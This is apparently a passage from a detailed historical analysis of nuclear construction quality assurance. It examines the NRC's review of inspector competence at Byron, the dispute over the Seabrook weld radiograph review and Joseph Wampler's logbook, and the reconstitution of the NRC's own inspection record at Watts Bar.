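The results also show that a certification file can be a poor guide to an inspector's performance. The NRC's resident inspector had decided that Tom Wells, a veteran weld inspector at Hatfield, lacked the required nuclear experience, yet reinspectors agreed with 96.9 per cent of his first three months of work. File reviews had also been inconsistent. In 1980, NRC staff had accepted all eight Hatfield files they examined.

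Sargent & Lundy then considered whether the discrepancies mattered, first by comparing them with current tolerances. This eliminated many of them, leaving 432 of Hatfield's 2,115 objective discrepancies. For the rest, its engineers either calculated the effect or used their judgment to compare the fault with the design margin, the spare strength in the design. They concluded that no discrepancy had design significance. This is a lower threshold than safety significance, so a fault below it cannot be significant for safety either.

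Del George testified that engineers had evaluated every discrepancy. But according to the appeal board's final ruling, they evaluated only a sample of Hatfield's discrepant welds, the largest group of faults in the programme. Many of these welds were in thin sheet steel, which inspectors had judged by a code written for structural steel. Del George expected a newer code for sheet steel to eliminate most of the complaints about surface finish. Contractors repaired all the faults that exceeded the limits of the mechanical engineers' code for pressure equipment. They repaired the others or left them "as is", just as Bechtel had left most of its misrouted cables.

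### Denied in January, licensed in October

On 13 January 1984, with only preliminary results in hand, the licensing board refused Byron an operating licence (LBP-84-2). The board found that Edison had not made sure that its contractors did the quality assurance work it had delegated to them. It was most concerned about Hatfield and Hunter, because Edison was reinspecting all the work of some other contractors with weak programmes but not all of theirs. The board also doubted whether the sample of inspectors was statistically reliable.

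Edison appealed, and on 7 May the appeal board sent the case back in ALAB-770. It agreed that Byron should not get a licence while there was real doubt about the inspectors, but thought the licensing board should have waited for the results instead of rejecting the application outright. The new hearing was to decide whether the programme had shown that Hatfield's and Hunter's inspectors were competent and could therefore "be presumed to have uncovered any construction defects of possible safety consequence". The appeal board also asked whether the contractors' own staff could be trusted to do the rechecking, whether the sample was enough to judge the other inspectors, and whether Edison had properly resolved every fault.

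After hearing the new evidence, the licensing board reversed itself on 16 October in LBP-84-41. It accepted the sample, the 90-day period and the pass marks, found the inspectors competent and authorised the licence. The local groups opposing the licence appealed, but the appeal board upheld the decision on 20 December in ALAB-793. In January, Fitzgerald (1985) sent the ruling to the NRC's commissioners and noted, in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, that nobody had petitioned them to review it.

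The new hearing also corrected a mistake about an equipment supplier, Systems Control Corporation. The licensing board had found the supplier's quality assurance unreliable and fraudulent, but set aside its safety concern in January because it understood that Edison was reinspecting everything the supplier had delivered. In fact, Edison had inspected only a sample. The NRC staff required more inspection and analysis, after which the board accepted everything except the cable tray hangers, which were still under review.

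### From competent inspectors to sound work

The appeal board reasoned that inspectors were competent if a qualified colleague could reproduce their verdicts. It inferred that if the sampled inspectors were competent, the old certification practices had worked, so the other inspectors were competent too. It then presumed that competent inspectors had found any significant defects.

The board kept this separate from the question of whether the work was good. It pointed out that the case had begun with bad files, and that nobody had found a significant defect that an inspector had missed. If the files had been good, probably no one would have raised the issue. The programme therefore only had to make up for what the files lacked to put Byron in the same position as any other plant. This is a reasonable answer to the legal question, but each step is weaker as evidence about the plant.

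The second step relies on a small number of people. Edison acknowledged that it had not designed the sample on a formal statistical basis, though it noted that a military sampling standard would have required only 13 inspectors from a group the size of Hatfield's. If ten of Hatfield's 86 inspectors had been incompetent, a random sample of 23 would have missed all ten about 4 per cent of the time, and if nine had been, it would have missed all nine about 5 per cent of the time. So if the 23 inspectors sampled were chosen at random and were all competent, the result is good evidence against nine or more incompetent inspectors. It is much weaker evidence against a few, because the sample would have missed two about 53 per cent of the time and three about 39 per cent. The 87,783 items that reinspectors checked at Hatfield do not strengthen the evidence about the other inspectors, because they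 all came from the same 23 people.

The third step assumes that inspectors write down what they see. Michael Smith, a former Hunter inspector, had testified that supervisors told inspectors to ignore misplaced pipe supports and leave them out of their records, on the understanding that a later procedure would catch them. Smith had no evidence that it did. An inspector who followed that instruction could be competent and still leave a false record. The reinspection could reveal this only if the sample included the support and it was still out of place.

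The licensing board also found that Hatfield's and Hunter's work was adequate, although it did not have to decide this. It recognised that the programme had limited value for judging the work, but was impressed that so many reinspections had found nothing significant. Reinspection of 73,349 Hunter items found no design-significant faults. If those items had been a random sample of the plant, that result would put the rate of such faults below about one in 24,000. They were not a random sample, and Edison itself said that it based its conclusion about the work on engineering judgment, not on the statistical analysis it had presented.

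Edison had better evidence about the work from a separate overinspection programme, which it had started in September 1982. Its quality assurance staff checked everything installed in a particular space or on a particular piece of equipment against the design documents, regardless of who had inspected it first. By July 1984 they had done more than 69 of these inspections, covering over 25,000 mechanical and 25,000 electrical items. Del George reported no significant construction faults. Because staff chose what to check by hardware rather than by inspector, they did not have to interpret an inspector's score.

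### An inspector who approves everything

Consider that problem with a hypothetical inspector who signs every form without looking at the work. Suppose 3 per cent of the work is defective and reinspectors later find every defect. The reinspectors will agree with the inspector 97 per cent of the time, and the inspector will pass.

An inspector who had caught nine in ten of the defects would have scored 99.7 per cent on the work that remained. More generally, if a fraction *d* of the work is defective, the inspector catches a fraction *c* of the defects, and the reinspectors repeat only accepted work, the agreement rate is

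(1 − *d*) / (1 − *cd*)

When *c* is zero, the rate is 1 − *d*. An inspector who approves everything will therefore fail the objective test only if the builders get more than 5 per cent of the work wrong, and the weld test only if they get more than 10 per cent wrong. This makes bad inspectors hardest to identify where the builders are good. The test works much better when 20 per cent of the work is wrong. An inspector who approves everything then scores 80 per cent, while one who catches four in five defects just passes the objective test, with 95.2 per cent.

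Whether this applies to Byron depends on whether the programme also gave inspectors credit for correctly rejecting work. The definition of agreement would have allowed such credit, because the reinspector compared the item with whatever condition the original record described. But Del George also testified that an item was not recreatable if workers had reworked it after the inspection, and rejected items are usually reworked. In ALAB-793, as circulated by Fitzgerald, the appeal board twice described the programme as a recheck of work the inspectors had accepted. Some rejected items may have remained in the sample because engineers accepted them without repair, but inspectors could have earned little credit for finding faults.

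Inspections of as-built dimensions largely avoid the difficulty, because the first inspector had to record a measurement and the reinspectors did not see it. An invented figure would seldom have matched the reinspectors' own. For most other attributes, it would have helped to know how often each inspector had originally rejected work.

As with the cables at Midland, the rates are more direct evidence about the work than about the inspectors. The boards used them to show that the inspectors were competent, and then presumed from this that the work was good. They could have estimated the quality of the work directly from the rates only if Edison had drawn its sample from the whole plant.

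### The first 90 days, and the work nobody sampled

Dev Kochhar, a witness for the opposing groups, thought Edison had picked the wrong 90 days. He argued that inspection is repetitive and dull, so a newly trained inspector will pay less attention as time passes. Edison had assumed that inspectors improve with practice. The licensing board excluded testimony from William Bleuel, a reliability engineer, that professional experience contradicted Edison's assumption.

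The boards rejected Kochhar's theory because they found that Kochhar's short-term studies did not adequately support it. They also considered it irrelevant, because the programme was meant to show whether inspectors were properly trained and qualified when they started. The appeal board called this a test of capability, not performance.

The first reason is a fair criticism of the evidence. The second is harder to reconcile with the rest of the ruling. Presuming that the inspectors found the significant defects over several years means assuming that they kept performing well, and a capable inspector who stops paying attention will miss defects. The board could reply that every plant relies on this assumption, and that nothing suggested Byron's inspectors were more easily bored than others. But Edison could have tested the assumption by rechecking some of each inspector's later work. It did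 have later results for Wells, and these were better, with 99.07 per cent agreement over 30 days, but they came just after recertification, when an inspector might well have been taking extra care.

The opposing groups, led by the Rockford League of Women Voters, objected that the programme had not rechecked enough of the work that mattered most for safety. It selected inspectors and dates, so which work in the plant it covered was largely a matter of chance. For example, no sampled Hatfield inspector had checked cable tray covers or cable tray identification in the first 90 days, so the programme had no results for either. Bleuel's excluded testimony sensibly proposed choosing the work to recheck by starting with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rank them by their consequences.

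The appeal board answered that the groups had misread its instructions, which concerned the inspectors' competence and not the work. The groups' lawyer conceded at the oral argument that Bleuel's analysis did not address competence. The objection failed because of the question the board had chosen, but it is still a good reason not to treat the programme as a survey of the plant.

Some work was also inaccessible. Tuetken estimated that about 80 per cent of Hatfield's past inspections and about 70 per cent of Hunter's could be repeated, but well under half of Pittsburgh's. Del George argued that hidden work was much like visible work and that the same people had inspected both. His argument is plausible for a pipe that runs partly through concrete.

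A separate check of Hatfield's cable tray hangers gives some idea of the risk. In 1982 the company had decided that 345 hangers were inaccessible behind fireproofing or inside walls, and that good weld records were enough to accept them. In 1984 an NRC inspector asked for the fireproofing to be removed. Reinspectors reported 129 apparent discrepancies on 119 hangers, but 91 of the discrepancies were gaps that inspectors were not required to check until that February. Further review found valid faults on 11 hangers, or about 3 per cent if the reinspectors reached all 345. Edison was still evaluating those 11 in July.

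### Contractors and designers checking their own work

The reinspectors worked for the same contractors as the people they were checking. Supervisors made sure nobody rechecked their own work, but the reinspector usually knew whose work it was. Reinspectors generally wrote their findings on a copy of the original record, which can bias an inspector toward the original findings. In March 1983, after talking to NRC staff, one contractor's supervisor told the lead inspectors to take new measurements first and then compare them with the old ones.

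Edison's main answer was a further check by Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory. In August and September 1983, Pittsburgh's inspectors checked about 1,185 items that 17 reinspectors at six other contractors had accepted. After a third party reviewed the rejected welds, nine items, or 0.8 per cent, were still discrepant. Pittsburgh's own work was also open to question, since NRC staff testified that the programme was testing its past inspections, including its earlier overinspections. But its inspectors had no obvious reason to protect another company's staff. The reinspectors had also been too strict in rejecting 1,150 Hatfield welds, which makes it unlikely that they were covering for colleagues.

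Pittsburgh's check did reveal that two inspectors could agree completely, and score well, while both missed the same defect. At Nuclear Installation Services Company, which installed the reactor vessels, Pittsburgh found four welds that should have gone through the full thickness of the metal but went only part of the way. The first inspectors and the reinspectors had all passed them. The installer blamed an unclear instruction sheet for leading both groups to inspect only the front of the weld. It asked Edison not to count the fault against the inspectors, which may have been fair.

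The opposing groups had a similar concern about Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant and was now deciding whether the builders' mistakes fitted within its own design margins. They said that it had not defined in advance what would count as acceptable "engineering judgment", and that an outside firm should therefore have done the evaluation. Charles Stokes, an engineer who testified for them, had reviewed many of the evaluations in detail, but under cross-examination he could give only one example of a lack of objectivity, that two of the firm's departments treated repeated loading differently. The licensing board found that the departments were working on different components under different codes.

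The appeal board saw no evidence that the judgments were wrong or that the firm's history with the plant had influenced them. The groups had earlier accepted that the record did not show a need for an independent evaluation. Even so, an outside engineer's agreement with the judgments would be stronger evidence than one critic's failure to find a bad one. Edison had obtained an independent review of the Systems Control equipment from Torrey Pines Technology, which examined the engineering basis for accepting the equipment and reinspected samples of it. The appeal board did not require an independent review of the Hatfield and Hunter discrepancies.

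## Seabrook: a full second review of weld radiographs, 1979 to 1992

Edison rechecked a sample of the work at Byron, whereas the licensee at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, said that its agent had checked the contractor's reading of every final radiograph of a field pipe weld. The NRC cited this review as one of its reasons for trusting the welds when it gave the plant a full-power licence in March 1990. Members of Congress then asked for proof that the review had covered every radiograph, and the NRC spent most of the next two years looking for it.

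The licensee was Public Service Company of New Hampshire, whose New Hampshire Yankee division ran the plant. *Response to Request for Information* (Feigenbaum, 1991), written by the division's head, describes each company's role. Yankee Atomic Electric Company managed quality assurance for the licensee. United Engineers and Constructors designed the plant and managed construction. Pullman-Higgins, a joint venture, installed the pipes and took most of the radiographs discussed here.

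### How a weld radiograph is taken, read and signed

A radiographer puts a radioactive source on one side of the pipe and film on the other. Metal absorbs radiation, so more of it passes through where there is a gas hole or a crack, leaving a dark mark on the film. The radiographer also places a penetrameter, a thin metal plate with small holes, beside the weld. If a reader can see the specified hole on the film, the picture was sharp enough to show flaws of about that size. At Seabrook, the specified hole was four times as wide as the plate was thick.

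After the film is developed, an interpreter uses a densitometer to measure how dark it is. The weld area may be at most 30 per cent darker or 15 per cent lighter than the film at the penetrameter. The interpreter then looks for flaws, and fills in and signs a radiographic inspection report.

According to a May 1983 memo by Pullman-Higgins's senior film examiner, the interpreter signed first, followed by the site's Level III examiner, the authorised nuclear inspector (an outsider required by the pressure-vessel code) and finally a Yankee Atomic reviewer. The film and signed report then went into a records vault. Level II is the minimum qualification for reading film, and Level III is the highest. The code required only one reading by someone qualified at Level II or above.

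A reader can reject a film because it shows a bad weld or because its quality is too poor to judge the weld. In the second case the weld may still be good, and much of the later argument depended on this difference.

Unlike most inspection records, radiographs preserve the evidence along with the verdict. A reviewer who had no part in the original inspection can read a 1979 film in 1991 and disagree with everyone who signed for it, while repeating a 1979 inspection of a cable now buried in a tray requires going to the tray.

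### Three levels of control

The licensee's safety analysis report, which it had to file with the NRC, divided quality assurance into three levels:

- Level 1 was quality control by the companies doing the work. Pullman-Higgins read its own film at this level.
- Level 2 was surveillance of the work and of the Level 1 checks. Yankee Atomic's staff did this on site.
- Level 3 was audits of the other two levels by Yankee Atomic's head office.

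The people checking at each level had to be independent of whoever did the work. In practice, the head-office engineer who led the radiography audits also settled disagreements about film for the site staff, but could not audit an area after interpreting film in it.

When Pullman-Higgins began to radiograph pipes in 1979, Yankee Atomic read all of its final film, according to a September letter from the NRC's acting chairman to members of Congress (Rogers 1990). Surveillance normally means sampling, and Yankee Atomic planned to cut back once the contractor had shown that it could find and correct its own faults. Reading everything was easy at first because few packages of film arrived. But the reviewers kept finding shortcomings, so they continued to read all of the film. In late 1984 managers considered letting Pullman-Higgins check only part of the film but rejected the idea.

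The contractor's early figures explain the caution. These are the shares of welds that Pullman-Higgins itself rejected from radiographs, as Feigenbaum reported them:

| Year | Radiographic tests | New welds rejected | Repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 23 | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| 1980 | 266 | 30.6% | 42.5% |
| 1981 | 739 | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| 1982 | 1,744 | 28.3% | 36.2% |
| 1983 | 1,670 | 13.8% | 20.2% |

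Feigenbaum put the industry norm for the weld rejection rate at about 25 per cent. Workers repaired the rejected welds, so a high rate did not mean that the finished pipes were bad. When the licensee's site manager complained about the rate in June 1980, he was worried about the cost of rework. But the more bad welds the welders made, the more the plant depended on the people reading the radiographs to catch them.

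### The NRC's own evidence

Rogers stressed that Yankee Atomic's review was only one source of confidence. The NRC had carried out more than 70 inspections of piping, welding and testing before it let the licensee load fuel in 1986. Its staff had examined over 200 finished welds with equipment from a mobile laboratory, taking new radiographs of some, and had looked at several hundred more during or after welding. Each pressure-piping system had also passed a water test at 125 per cent or more of its design pressure. The water test does not depend on anyone's eyesight, but it shows only that a pipe held pressure on the day of the test, and a pipe with a small crack can pass.

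The NRC also issued 28 notices of violation for piping, welding and related testing between 1978 and 1986, 23 of them from 1980 to 1983. These figures come from Rathbun's (1990) reply to a congressional aide, *Response to Dr. H. Myers' Requests of October 17, 1990*. They suggest that the inspectors were finding real problems and that there were fewer to find later.

One of the violations came from a team inspection that began on 21 June 1982. According to the team's report, five specialists spent two weeks at the site, or about 400 hours if they worked normal weeks. Using their own radiography, they found a rejectable flaw in a weld that Yankee Atomic had already passed. In response, Pullman-Higgins added its own Level III reading before sending film on.

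Rogers did not say how many of the 200 welds had failed, and the inspectors did not pick them at random. Even if the selection had been random and only that one weld had been bad, the NRC could have said with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 2.4 per cent of the welds were bad. That would still allow nearly 100 bad welds among the 4,177 film packages that Yankee Atomic eventually accepted.

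Another team came in April and May 1984, when construction had almost stopped, so its report concentrated on installed hardware. The team read more than 3,400 pieces of film. It found no deficiencies in the film that Yankee Atomic had reviewed, but many in the rest.

It is unclear how strongly this comparison supports the review, because Rogers and Feigenbaum described the unreviewed film differently. According to Rogers, it came from sources such as vendors that supplied components already welded, so the difference may partly reflect who made the welds and the film. Feigenbaum described it as a backlog that Pullman-Higgins had passed and Yankee Atomic had not yet reached. If Feigenbaum's account is right, the comparison is much stronger evidence for the review and reflects much worse on Pullman-Higgins.

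After the NRC licensed Seabrook, it set up an independent team to answer the concerns in Congress. The team worked from late March to mid-July 1990, according to the NRC's covering letter, and published its findings as NUREG-1425, *Welding and Nondestructive Examination Issues at Seabrook Nuclear Station* (Coley, Crowley and colleagues, 1990). R. L. Spessard, a co-author, had objected to the counting of attributes at Midland.

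The NRC chose team members with no significant earlier involvement in Seabrook's pipe welding. The team examined finished welds, film and records, and wrote up five interviews. Most of the documents came from the licensee's files, and the team leader regularly told the licensee what the team was finding. Rogers defended these briefings as normal inspection practice because they let the licensee produce missing records quickly. This approach is a reasonable way to find out whether a weld is sound, but a worse way to check the licensee's account of its own review.

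### A review beyond the codes that was still needed

The 1990 team concluded that Yankee Atomic's full review was "in excess of" the piping codes and the requirements normally applied under Appendix B, and that the extra review "needed to be performed" to find deficiencies the contractor had missed. The 1984 team had reasoned similarly. The NRC later explained that Pullman-Higgins's handling of film would have been a regulatory concern if the licensee had not been checking it.

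Five members of Congress, including Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Peter Kostmayer, asked how an activity could be essential to quality yet fall outside the rules. In December 1990 the NRC's chairman sent them the staff's answer (Carr, 1990). Appendix B required effective surveillance, and the film review was part of that surveillance. Only the decision to read all the film was voluntary. If Yankee Atomic had read less, the NRC would have judged whether the smaller review was effective.

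This answer resolves the legal contradiction, but it also implies that the code's minimum of one qualified reading by the contractor had not been good enough at Seabrook, and that the plant met the standard because the licensee reviewed the radiographs a second time without being ordered to.

The extra review is therefore evidence of a weak first inspection. It is evidence of good welds only if Yankee Atomic's reviewers caught nearly all the faults that Pullman-Higgins had let through. The number they caught cannot establish this unless the total number let through is also known. The same was true of Bechtel's inspectors at Midland.

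Congress asked how many welds had needed repair because of the second review, and Rogers replied that the NRC did not have this information. He added that the number did not affect the adequacy of the final welds, since Pullman-Higgins had corrected the problems the review found. That is true of the welds that were repaired, but the number would have been very useful for estimating how many bad welds remained.

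The available reject figures are sparse. Norton (1990), an investigator in the office of the NRC's Inspector General, pointed out that the table in NUREG-1425 listed 537 film packages for 1982 and only five rejects, two for film quality and three for paperwork. The table gave no reject data for the 636 packages from 1979 to 1981. Yankee Atomic returned unacceptable film to the contractor informally until about mid-1982, so the records are poorest for the years when the contractor was least experienced.

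The licensee's table probably missed many rejects. It showed only five in 537 packages, which would hardly make a review necessary. The licensee had compiled it from two kinds of formal report, leaving out everything before mid-1982 and anything the reviewers had dealt with by a brief letter.

For the second half of 1983, the licensee said that the review had found only one flaw for which the code required a field repair. That count may also be too low. When Yankee Atomic returned a film because it was too light or too dark, the contractor sometimes took a new one and found a bad weld, and the repair record did not necessarily mention Yankee Atomic.

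The 1990 team planned to ask questions about the Level III rereading of film but dropped some of them after deciding that it knew enough to judge safety. Carr (1991) told Congress in March that the extra information was "perhaps interesting from a statistical standpoint" but not worth the resources. Yet counting what each layer had caught was the best available way to test the argument that the layers together had caught enough.

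### Joseph Wampler's 787 welds

Better evidence about the first reading by the contractor, Pullman-Higgins, comes from Joseph Wampler, its Level III examiner from the end of August 1983 to 3 January 1984. By 1983 about 2,000 film packages had piled up, many awaiting the Level III reading that the contractor had promised after the 1982 inspection. Wampler worked through part of this backlog. After leaving, Wampler filed a complaint against the company with the Department of Labor, and the two sides settled.

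On 27 February 1990 Senator Kennedy wrote to the NRC that Wampler claimed to have rejected about 20 per cent of some 800 to 900 radiographs. The 1990 team got permission to copy Wampler's logbook, which listed 787 welds. The team put the reject rate at about 8 per cent for all reasons and about 6 per cent for weld quality alone, according to *Staff Response to the OIG Report* by Taylor (1992), then the NRC's executive director for operations.

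The industry norm of 25 per cent refers to the contractor's first look at new welds and is not directly comparable with these percentages. Wampler was rereading film that Pullman-Higgins had already accepted, so a reject rate of 6 per cent means that about 47 of the 787 accepted welds should not have been accepted.

Pullman-Higgins's first readers rejected about 30 per cent of the welds they judged in 1982 and 15 per cent in 1983. If 6 per cent of the welds they accepted were also bad, they caught 88 per cent of the bad welds at the 1982 rate and 75 per cent at the 1983 rate. With Wampler's alleged 20 per cent, they caught 69 and 47 per cent. These figures are rough because they assume that the backlog was typical and that Wampler was right every time. But even at 6 per cent, the first readers let through a good many bad welds.

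The log also shows that Wampler rejected dozens of welds for quality in about four months, while Yankee Atomic's records for the second half of 1983 identify one field repair. The contractor's own second reading, rather than Yankee Atomic's review, seems to have caught many of the defective welds in that period. The contractor did this second reading because NRC inspectors had found a flaw that Yankee Atomic missed.

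Wampler had also said that 16 nonconformance reports had not been written when the job ended. In 1984 the NRC identified only two of them. Its resident inspector checked how the contractor had handed over Wampler's records in general, because asking about 16 particular reports would have revealed who had complained. Using the logbook, the 1990 team identified 27 welds that had needed corrective action and found that all had since received it.

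### Did Yankee Atomic read every film?

The five members of Congress argued in October 1990 that the evidence did not show a full review before late 1983. Several facts supported them. No procedure required a full review until 1984, no document explained what a Yankee Atomic signature on a radiographic inspection report meant, and the surveillance reports covered only a fraction of the film. According to interview notes, Yankee Atomic's construction quality assurance manager said the full review dated from late 1983, although he later told the team, and then congressional staff, that it had been complete from the start.

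They also noticed that about 95 per cent of the welds in the 1990 team's sample had Yankee Atomic approvals dated after Wampler arrived. Seventy-two per cent of all the film packages dated from 1983 to 1986. Carr explained that the team had deliberately concentrated on the period around Wampler's employment and on welds likely to be bad. This was a sensible way to test the allegations, but it meant the sample contained very little from the years in dispute.

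The NRC based its case mainly on the signatures. Yankee Atomic's reviewers had signed or initialled and dated each inspection report, and the 1990 team consistently found these signatures and dates in the records it checked. Rathbun added that reviewers had withheld their signatures when they found problems, which suggests that signing was more than a formality.

Documents written before the dispute give some support to the claim of a full review. The contractor's May 1983 memo, which the licensee found in its files in November 1990, included a flowchart ending with Yankee Atomic's review. Its author was investigating a radiographer and had no reason to exaggerate what Yankee Atomic did. An NRC memo of January 1984 also described a full review that was already under way. Both memos are good evidence that the review was routine, but neither can show that every package went through it.

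Pullman-Higgins's own figures imply that about 1,960 of its radiographic tests had been accepted by the end of 1982, while Yankee Atomic had accepted only 1,173 packages. If the two counts are comparable, about 40 per cent of the accepted film had not yet cleared the second review. The members of Congress thought a full review should have exposed this backlog sooner. But Yankee Atomic could not read film that the contractor had not sent, and it could still read all of it eventually, so the backlog does not necessarily contradict the NRC's account. The harm came from the delay. The 1990 team concluded that Pullman-Higgins had taken so long to find its mistakes that welders and film readers kept repeating them, which violated NRC requirements.

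Yankee Atomic adopted a written procedure for the review in May 1984, and in July it added wording that covered "all" safety-related radiographs. In 1985 it went through the vault again to make sure its staff had reviewed the film. The procedure required it to keep the forms requesting reviews and summarizing results, but it did not, because the licensee regarded them as administrative and thought the signed inspection reports were enough. The NRC accepted that the signatures documented weld quality, but recorded a minor violation.

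Early in 1991, the NRC had to tell Congress that a film package was missing from the vault. The licensee still had a microfilm copy of the inspection report, which showed that Pullman-Higgins had accepted the weld. The licensee told the NRC that the missing package was an isolated case, but apparently also an exception to its claim of a full review by Yankee Atomic. On 22 February and again on 5 March, NRC staff asked for an explanation. The second reply did not assure them that the licensee had found the cause.

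The loss exposed a weakness in relying on signatures. An inspector can check that every envelope in a vault is signed without noticing that one is missing. Finding a missing envelope requires a list of what should be there, and in November 1990 Rathbun had told Congress that no complete list of the welds requiring radiography was readily available. On 19 March 1991 the NRC's regional administrator asked the licensee to compile that list from its as-built drawings and compare it with the vault's contents.

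The next day an NRC inspector found an inspection report without a Yankee Atomic signature, for a weld in the system that removes heat from the reactor after shutdown. An outside reader came to the site at once and found the film satisfactory. Taylor later wrote that more than 99.7 per cent of the weld radiograph records carried evidence of the review. If that refers to the 4,177 packages, no more than 12 lacked it. The voluntary review was therefore nearly complete, but the NRC had described it to Congress as a review of every film.

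### Rereading the film in 1991

A signature shows that a reviewer accepted the film, but the reviewer may have been wrong. The record check led the NRC to look at the film itself. Modes (1991), who ran the NRC's mobile laboratory, listed 39 welds that had raised questions and read the radiographs of 29. Six did not meet the code's sensitivity requirement because Modes could not see the required hole in the penetrameter.

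In 1981, a Yankee Atomic auditor had rejected part of the film for one of the six because it lacked the required sensitivity. Pullman-Higgins retook the radiograph that December, and Yankee Atomic accepted the new one in February 1982. Nine years later, Modes found that the film still lacked the required sensitivity.

The licensee disputed all six findings. It had some of the film digitised and said that the holes were visible. Reading film involves judgment, and some of Modes's initial concerns fell away on closer examination. One written criticism turned out to describe a different weld at the other end of the same film. Whichever side was right about the six, the 29 welds cannot give a failure rate for the plant, because they were chosen on the basis of doubts.

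The licensee then commissioned a stricter rereading of one group of films. Feigenbaum (1991) reported the results in September in *Supplemental Submittal for the Radiograph Reinterpretation Program Completion Report*. Of 90 film packages, 47 did not show strict compliance with the code's film quality rules. The six from Modes and one from a later NRC inspection brought the number of radiograph sets that needed retaking to 54.

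For 45 of the 54, the licensee agreed that both Pullman-Higgins and Yankee Atomic had been wrong to accept the film. All 45 had the same fault and involved welds on pipes three inches in nominal diameter, radiographed through both walls at once. Radiation passes through much more metal near the edge of such a pipe than at the centre, so the film gets lighter very quickly towards the edge. In the licensee's example, two rays that struck the film less than four-tenths of an inch apart had passed through 1.15 and 2.26 inches of steel. The film had no markers to show where the area to be judged ended, and the readers had taken too few densitometer measurements near the edge.

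Two organisations had made the same mistake 45 times, so their readings were not independent checks on this point. This is less surprising given that Yankee Atomic's 1984 procedure required reviewers to use the same methods and criteria as the original readers. Such a review was well suited to catching careless readings but unlikely to reveal a fault in the method.

In its rereading, the licensee also left out packages that the NRC had previously read and accepted. Reviewing them might have shown whether the NRC's own readers had overlooked the light edges too.

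### Were the welds good?

To find out whether the welds behind the poor film were bad, the licensee took new radiographs of all 54. Independent Level III readers found that the 47 welds from the licensee's own rereading met the code, and the licensee reported that the other seven did too. If the 54 had been a random sample, this result would put the share of bad welds below about 5.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The licensee selected them because their film was doubtful, so they are a useful test of whether bad welds had been missed because of the poor film.

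The weld with the missing package had other evidence in its favour. Inspectors had tested it with ultrasound in January 1986 and checked its surface with a penetrating dye two weeks later. The licensee planned to take a new radiograph at the next refuelling.

In a sample weighted towards likely problems, the 1990 team found one weld with a flaw that every earlier reader of the radiographs had missed. The flaw was line-shaped and an eighth of an inch longer than the code allowed. The licensee's engineers concluded that the weld was still fit for service, and the team agreed.

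The welds were probably good. The best evidence is the physical tests: the NRC's own examination of more than 200 welds, the water tests, the checks in 1986 and the new radiographs of 1991. Yankee Atomic's review adds some support because its readers caught faults, but the review alone would not have shown how many they missed.

### What the NRC could show in March 1990

Senator Kennedy's letter about Wampler was dated 27 February, and the NRC commissioners were due to meet on 1 March to consider Seabrook's full-power licence. The regional staff had about 24 hours to review the allegations. In a memo of 28 February, they concluded that Kennedy had raised no new safety issue, but admitted that they had not had time to answer his 15 questions in detail.

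The memo said that a 20 per cent reject rate in the first review by a Level III examiner was "not unusual". The Inspector General investigated this sentence, among others, in report 90-31H. Taylor's response reproduces the findings:

- Nobody could establish who had written the sentence.
- The officials who approved it offered little factual support.
- Wampler's had not always been the first Level III reading, because some of the first readers also held that qualification.
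- The memo did not make clear whether the comparison was with other plants or with Seabrook's past, or whether "reject" included poor film and paperwork errors.

The last of these weakens the argument most. High reject rates were common in the industry for new welds, which is different from rejecting a large share of the film that a contractor has already accepted. The staff had access to a retired NRC examiner who had inspected welding at 95 other nuclear plants. His opinion may well have been right, but Taylor agreed that most of the support for the sentence had been the staff's "undocumented technical judgment", which nobody outside the agency could check.

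The memo also wrongly stated that Yankee Atomic's full film review took place after Wampler left, although it was already under way before then. Someone had altered the draft without the author's knowledge, and the investigators could not find out who.

The NRC told Kostmayer that its 1984 inspection report supported the claim of a full review, but the Inspector General found that it did not. According to the report, the licensee's programme did not provide for a review of radiographs before they went into the vault. One of the 1984 inspectors had written in a draft that the full review needed to continue, and had complained that the procedures did not specify for how long it would. Only some members of that team knew that the review covered everything. In May 1990 the NRC acknowledged to Kennedy that a reader could not establish from its inspection reports that the review had been done in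 full.

The Inspector General also criticised Yankee Atomic's informal return of film as a violation of Appendix B, and the staff agreed about the practice before mid-1982. There was no evidence that NRC inspectors had known about it at the time. The investigation also found no evidence that the staff had tried to mislead Congress or that, as Wampler alleged, Yankee Atomic had improperly dropped a plan to report the high reject rate.

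Taylor accepted almost all the findings but defended the licence. He wrote that the commission had reasonable assurance on 1 March 1990, and that two years of further work had confirmed that the field welds had no safety problems at the time of licensing. That work supports his view of the welds, but it cannot show that the NRC had good enough reasons then, because the agency had not yet read the logbook, checked the vault or seen the new radiographs.

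By then the NRC had its own inspections and the water tests, which were probably a sufficient basis for the decision. But it lacked a record of what Yankee Atomic had reviewed, how often it had found problems and why the inspectors trusted it. Taylor promised new guidance by July 1992 so that construction inspection reports could stand on their own. The NRC also planned to keep its staff on construction sites more continuously, so that less of the evidence would depend on individual inspectors' memories.

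## Watts Bar: rebuilding the regulator's own inspection record

At Watts Bar, in southeastern Tennessee, the NRC had to work out which of its own required inspections it had done, whereas at Seabrook it had struggled to show that the licensee had checked every radiograph. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, received permits to build two reactors at Watts Bar in 1973. The NRC licensed the first in 1995 and the second in 2015, and each time it had to decide what it could still conclude from its old inspection reports.

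By 1985 the NRC had finished Manual Chapter 2512, its standard construction inspection programme, at Unit 1. In February of that year TVA certified that Watts Bar was ready for an operating licence. In September the NRC asked TVA how it would deal with a large number of deficiencies. According to the NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Q-List Corrective Action Program Plan*, TVA withdrew the certification in April 1986 after employees had raised more than 5,000 concerns. Completing the inspection programme had therefore not been enough to show that the plant was ready.

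TVA spent much of the next decade on corrections. The NRC's *Change Notice 96-006* lists 28 TVA programmes, each with its own NRC inspection instruction, on subjects including cables, welding, concrete and quality assurance records. NRC inspectors kept visiting, but they did not match their inspections to the requirements of Manual Chapter 2512. By the mid-1990s the NRC had a finished checklist for a plant that TVA had since partly reworked, and ten years of newer reports that nobody had compared with the checklist.

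The NRC called the comparison a "reconstitution" of its inspection programme and published the Unit 1 results as NUREG-1528. It gives the background in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Construction Inspection Program* (2012), better known as Manual Chapter 2517, where it also acknowledges weaknesses in the site's original inspection programme.

### Matching old reports to procedures at Unit 1

Each procedure in Manual Chapter 2512 lists checks of hardware and paperwork. For the reconstitution, an inspector went through the reports of inspections made since 1 January 1986 and marked which checks they satisfied. The inspector then tried to make the remaining checks that the plant's state of construction still allowed.

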